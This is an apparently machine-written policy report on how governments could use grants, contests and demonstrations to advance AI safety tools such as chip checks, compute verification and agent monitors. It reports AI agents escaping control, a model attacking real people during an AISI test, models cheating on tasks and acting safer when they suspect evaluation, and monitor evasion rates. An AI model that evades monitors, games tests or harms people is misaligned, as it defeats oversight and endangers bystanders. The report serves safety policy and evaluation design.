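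These are research grants, and AISI does not require a public demonstration. Expert reviewers chose the projects by judging proposals, not working systems. This suits questions for which nobody yet knows what a successful demonstration would look like. Proving that a promising method cannot work is useful research, but a contest would probably count it as a failure. The disadvantage is that AI companies and regulators have no common test for comparing the 60 projects' results.

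The UK government announced the grants in February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which promised a second round that summer. By August, applications were closed and AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Despite the delay, the government has continued to fund AI safety work. The October package gave AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards.

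### DARPA's work on reliable software and AI

ARIA's cybersecurity contest builds on HACMS, a DARPA programme that applied mathematical proofs to the software that controls vehicles. DARPA had attackers try to break into real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board, and the components with proofs withstood the attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS at DARPA, now runs ARIA. Her move is a clear example of knowledge spilling over, though to another government agency rather than a private firm.

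HACMS demonstrated that proofs could protect a real machine, but they remained too expensive for ordinary companies. ARIA is now testing whether AI can reduce that cost.

DARPA has other programmes on the reliability of AI itself. AI Quantified, which it announced in 2024, looks for mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will work and when it will fail. SABER is setting up a team to attack military AI systems in realistic conditions. Both programmes include tests, but neither is a public contest like the AI Cyber Challenge. Private developers may benefit from published methods, but are unlikely to learn much from tests whose results the military keeps secret.

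### What the United States has ordered and proposed

Most American measures that mention AI safety tools have little or no legal force.

| Measure | Legal status | What it calls for | Demonstration of a safety tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | White House policy, not a law | Research on interpretability, control and robustness | Suggested, with no date |
| AI Grand Challenges bill, 2024 | Expired with that Congress | Government prizes for AI research | Possible, but not required |
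| Chip Security bill, 2025 | Proposal before Congress | Location checks on exported advanced chips | None before the rule applies |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | Executive order | An AI platform for scientific research | None |

The Action Plan recommends that DARPA lead a programme to make AI systems interpretable, controllable and robust to attempts to mislead them. It also suggests that agencies organise a hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses in AI systems. That could become a public demonstration, but the plan sets no budget, deadline or standard, so an agency could carry out the recommendation by funding a few research papers.

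The AI Grand Challenges bill would have required the US National Science Foundation to offer prizes of at least $1 million. Safety and interpretability were among many possible subjects, along with health, energy and farming, so the foundation could have complied without holding a contest on safety. Sponsors can reintroduce a bill after it expires, but it cannot fund prizes until Congress passes it and provides the money.

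A bill like this would also need good tests. *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing* (Regli, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2026) argues that progress towards a grand challenge should be measurable. It describes four challenges that computing researchers set in 2003. One was to end, within ten years, denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website with traffic. A review two decades later found that researchers had met none of the four, partly because the problems were complex and technology changed quickly. It also found that some of the goals were too subjective. "Make AI understandable" would be too subjective as well. A contest could instead ask teams to find the hidden goals in at least eight of ten specially trained models within a week.

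The Chip Security bill, by contrast, would force adoption rather than require a demonstration. The Commerce Department would have six months after the bill became law to require location checks on advanced chips before companies could export them. If the checks were easy to fool, the government might find out only after companies had fitted them to many chips. A public trial beforehand would cost little by comparison, but it would give smugglers more time.

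### The Genesis Mission's deadline

President Trump's Genesis Mission order of 24 November 2025 directed the Department of Energy to connect government supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data into one platform that AI systems could use for research. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises the order's deadlines. The department had to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" on at least one scientific challenge within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, if Congress had provided the money.

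On 24 June, 58 days before that date, the department's nuclear weapons agency announced a test vehicle called Aires Tide. The agency had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to get the vehicle from design to flight testing faster and more cheaply. NNSA (2026) called this "the first tangible demonstration of the platform". By the agency's account, then, the department demonstrated the platform in time.

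It is less certain that the department met the order's precise requirement. One completed project shows that engineers could use parts of the platform, but an operating capability suggests something other researchers could use repeatedly. The order gave no measure for telling the two apart, and the department was judging its own work. As the deadlines approached, an Energy official said the department would deliver the mission's goals "on an ongoing basis", according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. That wording makes it harder to say exactly when the department succeeded or failed.

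The test required by the Genesis order did not cover safety, such as whether the AI gives reliable answers or stays within its instructions. The order does require the platform to be secure, as a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee notes, but this mainly protects sensitive data and equipment from outsiders. The department could have added a safety test at little cost, for example by planting errors in the data and measuring how often the system detected them. The order shows that a president can set a deadline for an AI demonstration, and a later order could do the same for a safety tool.

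### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They were especially concerned about automated development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors. The letter has no legal force, and signing it did not commit any company to slowing down.

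The open letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* (thezvi) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it hoped to help the government and other companies develop these tools.

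A company can already slow its own work. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July breach had forced the company to pause its model training. But a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, and it cannot easily tell whether they have paused too. The most useful tools would therefore let companies and governments check one another's claims without learning all their secrets.

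Four tools that could help with this are specific enough to demonstrate:

| Tool | Possible test | What to measure | Existing prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location check | Secretly move some chips to another country | Moved chips detected and honest owners wrongly accused | Nvidia software, which the company had demonstrated privately by late 2025 |
| Check on what chips are computing | Hide a large training run among ordinary work | Hidden runs found, cost and secrets revealed | A method tested on small language models |
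| Monitor for AI agents | Have agents try to evade a limit on their research | Attempts caught, false alarms and time taken to stop the agent | AI companies' monitors of their own agents |
| Gauge of AI's effect on research speed | Give researchers similar tasks with and without AI | Difference in time and quality | A randomised trial with software developers |

The second of these tools would be the most directly useful for enforcing a limit on training. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a version in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the data used. An inspector picks a few intervals, repeats the training from one copy to the next, and checks that the result matches the later copy. Faking a consistent record should be difficult, and repeating a few intervals takes far less computation than repeating the whole run.

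Inspectors would also have to look for training that the developer had not declared. Suppose that a company secretly uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, and that inspecting a chip always reveals what it is doing. The chance that inspectors find at least one of these chips is:

With 100 chips chosen at random: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 300 chips: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of inspections needed depends mainly on the share of chips the company misuses, not on how many it owns, so the method could work even in a very large data centre. But inspectors will find nothing if the forbidden chips are in a building they do not know about. A realistic demonstration would therefore need to include hidden chips as well as false records, and an independent team rewarded for cheating successfully.

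A gauge of research speed is easier to build but harder to interpret. In 2025 the evaluation group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. AI agents have since improved so much that this result is out of date, but researchers could repeat the method inside AI companies. However, a company's overall progress also depends on its computing power and choice of projects, so faster work on individual tasks may not speed up its research as a whole.

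None of these prototypes has gone through a public test in which rival companies or governments tried to cheat. Some of ARIA's work could help prepare for one. Its targets include the software that runs AI models in data centres, for which it wants proofs that nobody can tamper with a model or read another customer's data. A tool that reports what chips are computing would need similar protection, because a company that controls the computer could otherwise alter the report before an inspector sees it.

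## Whether demonstrations could steer AI towards safety

A company may decline to build a safety tool because most of the benefit would go to others. Suppose a method for checking what AI chips are computing would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $2 million to each of 20 companies. Together they would gain $40 million, but none of them would spend $10 million to gain $2 million. A patent might let one company charge the rest, but it would help less if the main benefit went to the public, because the public does not pay companies for preventing accidents.

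This argument applies to some tools more than others. AI companies already have reasons to monitor their own agents, because an agent that attacks another firm is expensive and embarrassing for its developer. They also sell coding tools, so they profit when their models get better at repairing software. They have much less reason to build tools that let outsiders check their claims.

Where companies underinvest, a public test could draw engineers to the problem, as DARPA's driverless races did. It could also give buyers and regulators a common way to compare products. A small firm with no reputation could use a good result to win customers or investors, although awards from the energy agency ARPA-E gave start-ups no clear advantage in raising venture capital.

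### Protective technologies first

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes changing the relative timing of innovations to reduce a specific risk. A government can delay dangerous technologies, speed up protective ones so that they arrive first, or do both, but a demonstration can only help speed up the protective ones.

*Differential Technology Development* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with introducing the idea. It distinguishes technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, technologies that defend against it, and substitutes that do the same job with less risk. A monitor built into an AI agent would belong to the first group, and a tool that repairs software flaws would belong to the second.

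Sandberg is doubtful about bans on technologies that many people want and can develop cheaply in secret. A ban can fail if just one developer ignores it, whereas a protective technology may need only one willing funder.

What matters is the gap between the two arrival dates. Suppose that a dangerous AI capability will arrive in 60 months and the tool that protects against it in 72, leaving people exposed for a year. A programme that brings the tool forward by 18 months would have it ready six months early. But if the same research also brings the dangerous capability forward by 10 months:

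Dangerous capability: 60 − 10 = 50 months

Protective tool: 72 − 18 = 54 months

People would still be exposed for four months. If the research sped up both by 18 months, the gap would not change at all.

Sandberg expects the approach to work best when a tool acts directly on the danger, people can agree on whether it works, and engineers can build on existing technology. Encryption that resists quantum computers is a good example because researchers know which codes a powerful quantum computer could break and can replace them before anyone builds one. A location check on AI chips is similar because it acts directly on smuggling and has a clear test, which is whether it detects a moved chip. Research that explains how models work is a harder case because it could help developers build more capable models as well as find a model's hidden goal.

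Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that governments can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. There is moderate evidence that public programmes brought forward driverless cars and a cheaper rocket, but nobody has measured by how much, so a government could not count on gaining a particular number of months.

### A small programme in a fast-moving industry

Public programmes are small compared with AI companies' budgets. ARIA has £59 million for its entire Safeguarded AI programme. Public funding was also small in fusion, where federal commitments to companies in the milestone programme were about 2% of what those companies had raised privately.

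However, a safety programme only has to add noticeably to what companies spend on one neglected tool, not match a company's whole budget. Sandberg notes that the first studies in a new field often yield a lot of knowledge, while later ones need more effort for each advance. Recognition may also matter more than money. In the Royal Agricultural Society's contests, extra medals raised patenting more than extra prize money did. These arguments are good for tools that small teams can build and test, but weaker for tools that need a company's newest models or data centres, because the company could refuse to take part.

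The speed of AI progress is a more serious problem. Within about six months, general coding agents caught up with the AI Cyber Challenge's finalists at repairing flaws. Research findings can become outdated even faster. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes pointing out something that AI models could not do, four days before a new model did it.

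Organisers can respond by running short rounds with the latest models in each. ARIA plans eight-week cycles but has not yet shown that they work. It would help even more to choose a problem that general progress in AI is unlikely to solve, unlike software repair.

Monitoring may be such a problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

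One reason is that models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without showing its working. The best model AISI had tested before could manage only six-minute problems. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning therefore has less to check. A contest for better monitors is less likely to become redundant when the next model appears, although that model may defeat the winning monitor.

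### Winning the test without solving the problem

Teams may learn to score well on a test without making anything safer. A benchmark called R-Judge shows how easily this can happen. It contains 571 records of AI agents at work, and the model being tested has to label each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

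F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels everything unsafe has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that this score is higher than those of five of the 21 real models they tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Averaging the accuracy on safe records with the accuracy on unsafe records would fix the problem, because the program would then score 50%, from 100% on one group and 0% on the other.

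*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), a comparison of five benchmarks for harmful behaviour, concludes that a score reflects how testers ran the test as well as the model. AI systems may also look for shortcuts of their own. AISI once accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity task, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing system.

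The best protection is to keep the test cases secret, replace them often and penalise both missed dangers and false alarms. Replacing them may not cost much. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that, for several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions could stand in for the full set, which would cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. But those questions may no longer predict scores on the full set once teams know what they are, so organisers would need a large reserve of questions.

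### Do safety tests measure general capability?

A contest could also make AI more capable in general, and so lead to dangerous capabilities sooner. The best-known research on the overlap between safety and general capability is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), whose title refers to presenting an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. They then compared how this score and various safety benchmarks ranked the models. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant safer behaviour.

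| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
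| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA were therefore as closely related to general capability as an ordinary capability test. A team could win a contest based on either by entering a more capable model. More capable models did worse on the tests with negative correlations, so a contest on sycophancy would be harder to win this way.

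Newer studies mostly support the conclusion that the answer depends on the benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to scores on other benchmarks on the same subject. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to score worse. The patterns were similar among models released before and after October 2024.

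Benchmarks for AI agents give less consistent results. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge were better at completing tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models). In a larger sample of 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, which is too uncertain to show a trend in either direction. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether agents choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety.

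Researchers also disagree about whether safety is one property or several. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three properties explained most of the differences between models: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness and the handling of harm in context. But *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports that 37 kinds of behaviour, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, reflect one general factor. Similar test methods might partly explain why scores for these behaviours are correlated. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks often gave similar rankings because they used the same scoring format, even when they covered different subjects.

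None of these studies measures how safety research affects capability. They compare finished models, so they can show that capable models score well on a test, but not that work on the test made them capable. A test whose scores correlate only weakly with capability may still be badly designed and measure nothing useful.

Organisers could reduce the risk by giving every team the same AI models and scoring only what each team's tool adds. They could also test whether the tool makes those models better at ordinary work. This test would not catch every side effect, since a company might later use a published method to train a stronger model. A sponsor could prefer tools that are hard to use in that way, such as chip checks.

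### A sponsor with something to promote

A government that has paid for a safety programme will want to announce success, and the automated-highway consortium of the 1990s showed how promoting a programme can affect its evaluation. AI testing has a milder version of this problem. In December 2025 a British government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, announced a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in safeguards. The institute's testers had needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for the next.

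AISI also helps companies strengthen their safeguards, so the government was partly praising its own work, though it acknowledged in the release that every system remained vulnerable. The time needed to defeat a safeguard is a useful measure, but without a comparison it cannot show how much of the improvement came from AISI's help.

A sponsor can make its judgements more credible by promising in advance to publish failures, including its own. AISI reported in August 2026 that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). This shows that a government tester can disclose its own mistakes, but with a separate judge, disclosure would not depend on the sponsor's willingness.

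An independent judge may be hard to find. The fusion programme struggled to find reviewers with no ties to the companies, and AI experts often have ties to AI companies. Where a result is easy to observe, such as whether a monitor stopped a particular action, the judge needs less expertise and has less room for bias.

### How many trials a safety claim needs

Even an honest test can be too small to support the claim that its sponsor wants to make. Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a system failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

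(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of trials. The inequality reverses because the logarithm of 1 − p is negative:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate below 1 in 100: n ≥ −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005 ≈ 298.1, so 299 trials

For a failure rate below 1 in 1,000: n ≥ −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2, so 2,995 trials

A claim ten times stronger thus needs about ten times as many trials. Testers who plan from the start to allow one failure also need more trials, 473 instead of 299 to support the 1-in-100 claim.

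The trials must be independent and resemble the situations the system will face in use. Testing ten attacks in thirty slightly different versions each would make 300 trials but provide much less evidence than testing 300 unrelated attacks.

The calculation also assumes that nobody hides the failures. A system that fails once in 100 uses has a 5% chance of passing 299 trials by luck. If 20 such systems enter a contest, the chance that at least one passes is:

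1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Someone who saw only the winner's perfect record might trust it too much. Publishing every entry's results would show how many systems were tested, and putting the winner through a second set of trials would catch most lucky passes.

### When a model suspects a test

The calculation fails if a system behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, because the trials then measure the wrong failure rate. In 96% of episodes in one of the tests that AISI reported in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to near the American level.

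Suppose that a system always behaves well when it suspects a test and otherwise fails once in 100 tasks. In ordinary use it suspects nothing, but it suspects 96% of the trials. Its failure rate in testing would be:

0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

The chance that it passes all 299 trials is then:

(1 − 0.0004)²⁹⁹ ≈ 89%

The testers would think a system this unreliable had only a 5% chance of passing. They would need about 7,500 trials to restore the intended confidence, and no number of trials would be enough if the system recognised every one.

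This is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not change its behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and found signs that test awareness had influenced a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company said little about whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

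Direct experiments have produced conflicting results. peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. This fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work tentative, and this comparison used only one task environment.

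*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, found the opposite effect, with all six models studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them worse. A test can therefore make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so testers cannot correct for this by assuming that every score is too high.

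Test awareness also makes good test results harder to interpret. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The models may have become more honest, better at recognising the tests, or both. peralice found that Fable 5.2 rarely cheated in most tests built to catch cheating but still exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming test.

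Bad behaviour in a test is still useful evidence, and a buyer may learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied the AISI incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting such behaviour as a sign of misalignment even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

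### A possible contest for AI monitors

A government could apply these lessons by holding a contest for monitors that stop AI agents' dangerous actions. Such a contest is clearly needed. In AISI's least protected simulated test environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor could see the model's actions but not its written reasoning. Mythos refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all episodes. AISI had tested a version of Mythos without its normal safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes. AISI still treats monitoring as a core way to stop agents before they cause harm.

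**Hidden test cases.** Government departments that already use AI agents would let the teams' monitors watch those agents. The organisers would secretly insert imitation attacks, such as an attempt to copy a fake password file, among the agents' normal actions. An AI monitor would find it harder to recognise these attacks as tests than attacks in an artificial environment. A monitor would have to catch 299 varied attacks without a miss to support a claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 attacks of this kind. The organisers would also count false alarms, so that a monitor could not win by blocking everything.

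A separate team would try to evade each monitor and earn a reward for every success. These attempts would reveal weaknesses but would not count towards the 299 trials, because those must be independent and the team would learn from each attempt.

An independent body that neither builds AI agents nor sells monitors would choose the cases and judge the results. Its budget would be fixed, so it would gain nothing from declaring a winner, and it could withhold the prize.

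The judge would publish the results of every entry, including failures and entries that teams wanted to withdraw. It would briefly withhold the details of a successful evasion while the teams repaired their monitors.

Every team would use the same AI models, and the judge would compare each team's monitor with a simple one that used the same model and a short instruction to look for trouble. If the simple monitor missed 10% of attacks and a team's monitor missed 2%, the team would get credit for the difference. The judge would also measure any gain in general capability by checking whether the agents completed more ordinary work with the monitor than without it. A large increase would suggest that the monitor could advance capability as well as safety.

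Before the contest, the departments would agree to pay a stated price for a monitor that passed. A regulator could later require companies to use monitors that meet the same standard, but only after several rounds had shown that the standard was achievable and hard to cheat.

The historical record supports some of these choices much better than others.

| Choice | Evidence from earlier programmes | Support |
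|---|---|---|
| A buyer who commits in advance | NASA's contracts kept its cargo companies flying, while coal plants with carbon capture failed for lack of a market | Good, though promising products also attract buyers |
| Hidden test cases | DARPA kept its 2005 course secret until two hours before the race, and it used new software flaws in 2025 | Moderate; they made the tests harder to rehearse |
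| Several rounds | Five vehicles finished DARPA's second desert race after none had finished the first | Moderate, where another round is affordable |
| An independent judge | The highway consortium favoured its own technology, but NASA judged its own programme without much harm | Moderate, mainly where results need interpretation |
| Published failures | Records of losing entries helped researchers study the agricultural prizes | Good for evaluation; the effect on companies is conjecture |
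| A rule based on the test | No programme among the six cases led to one | Conjecture |
| A measure of capability gained | No earlier programme tried to limit its side effects in this way | Conjecture |
| Test cases hidden in real work | DARPA and NASA tested in realistic settings, but their machines could not suspect a test | Conjecture |

The sponsor should also avoid a political deadline, because the rush to bring test reactors to criticality by 4 July 2026 made it harder for outsiders to challenge changes to the safety rules. A round could instead start when the test cases are ready and end after a fixed number of trials.

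The sponsor could test whether the contest changed private development by rotating the prizes, as the agricultural society did. One year might be for monitors, the next for chip checks and the third for tools that find hidden goals in models. Evaluators could then compare new products and published research on each subject in years with and without a prize. A few cycles would provide only weak evidence, and AI may change too quickly for a three-year rotation, but shorter turns might leave teams too little time to build anything. A quicker check would be to compare the simple monitor with the teams' entries after the latest models came out. If it did as well, companies would probably not need the contest, and the sponsor could move its money to another tool.
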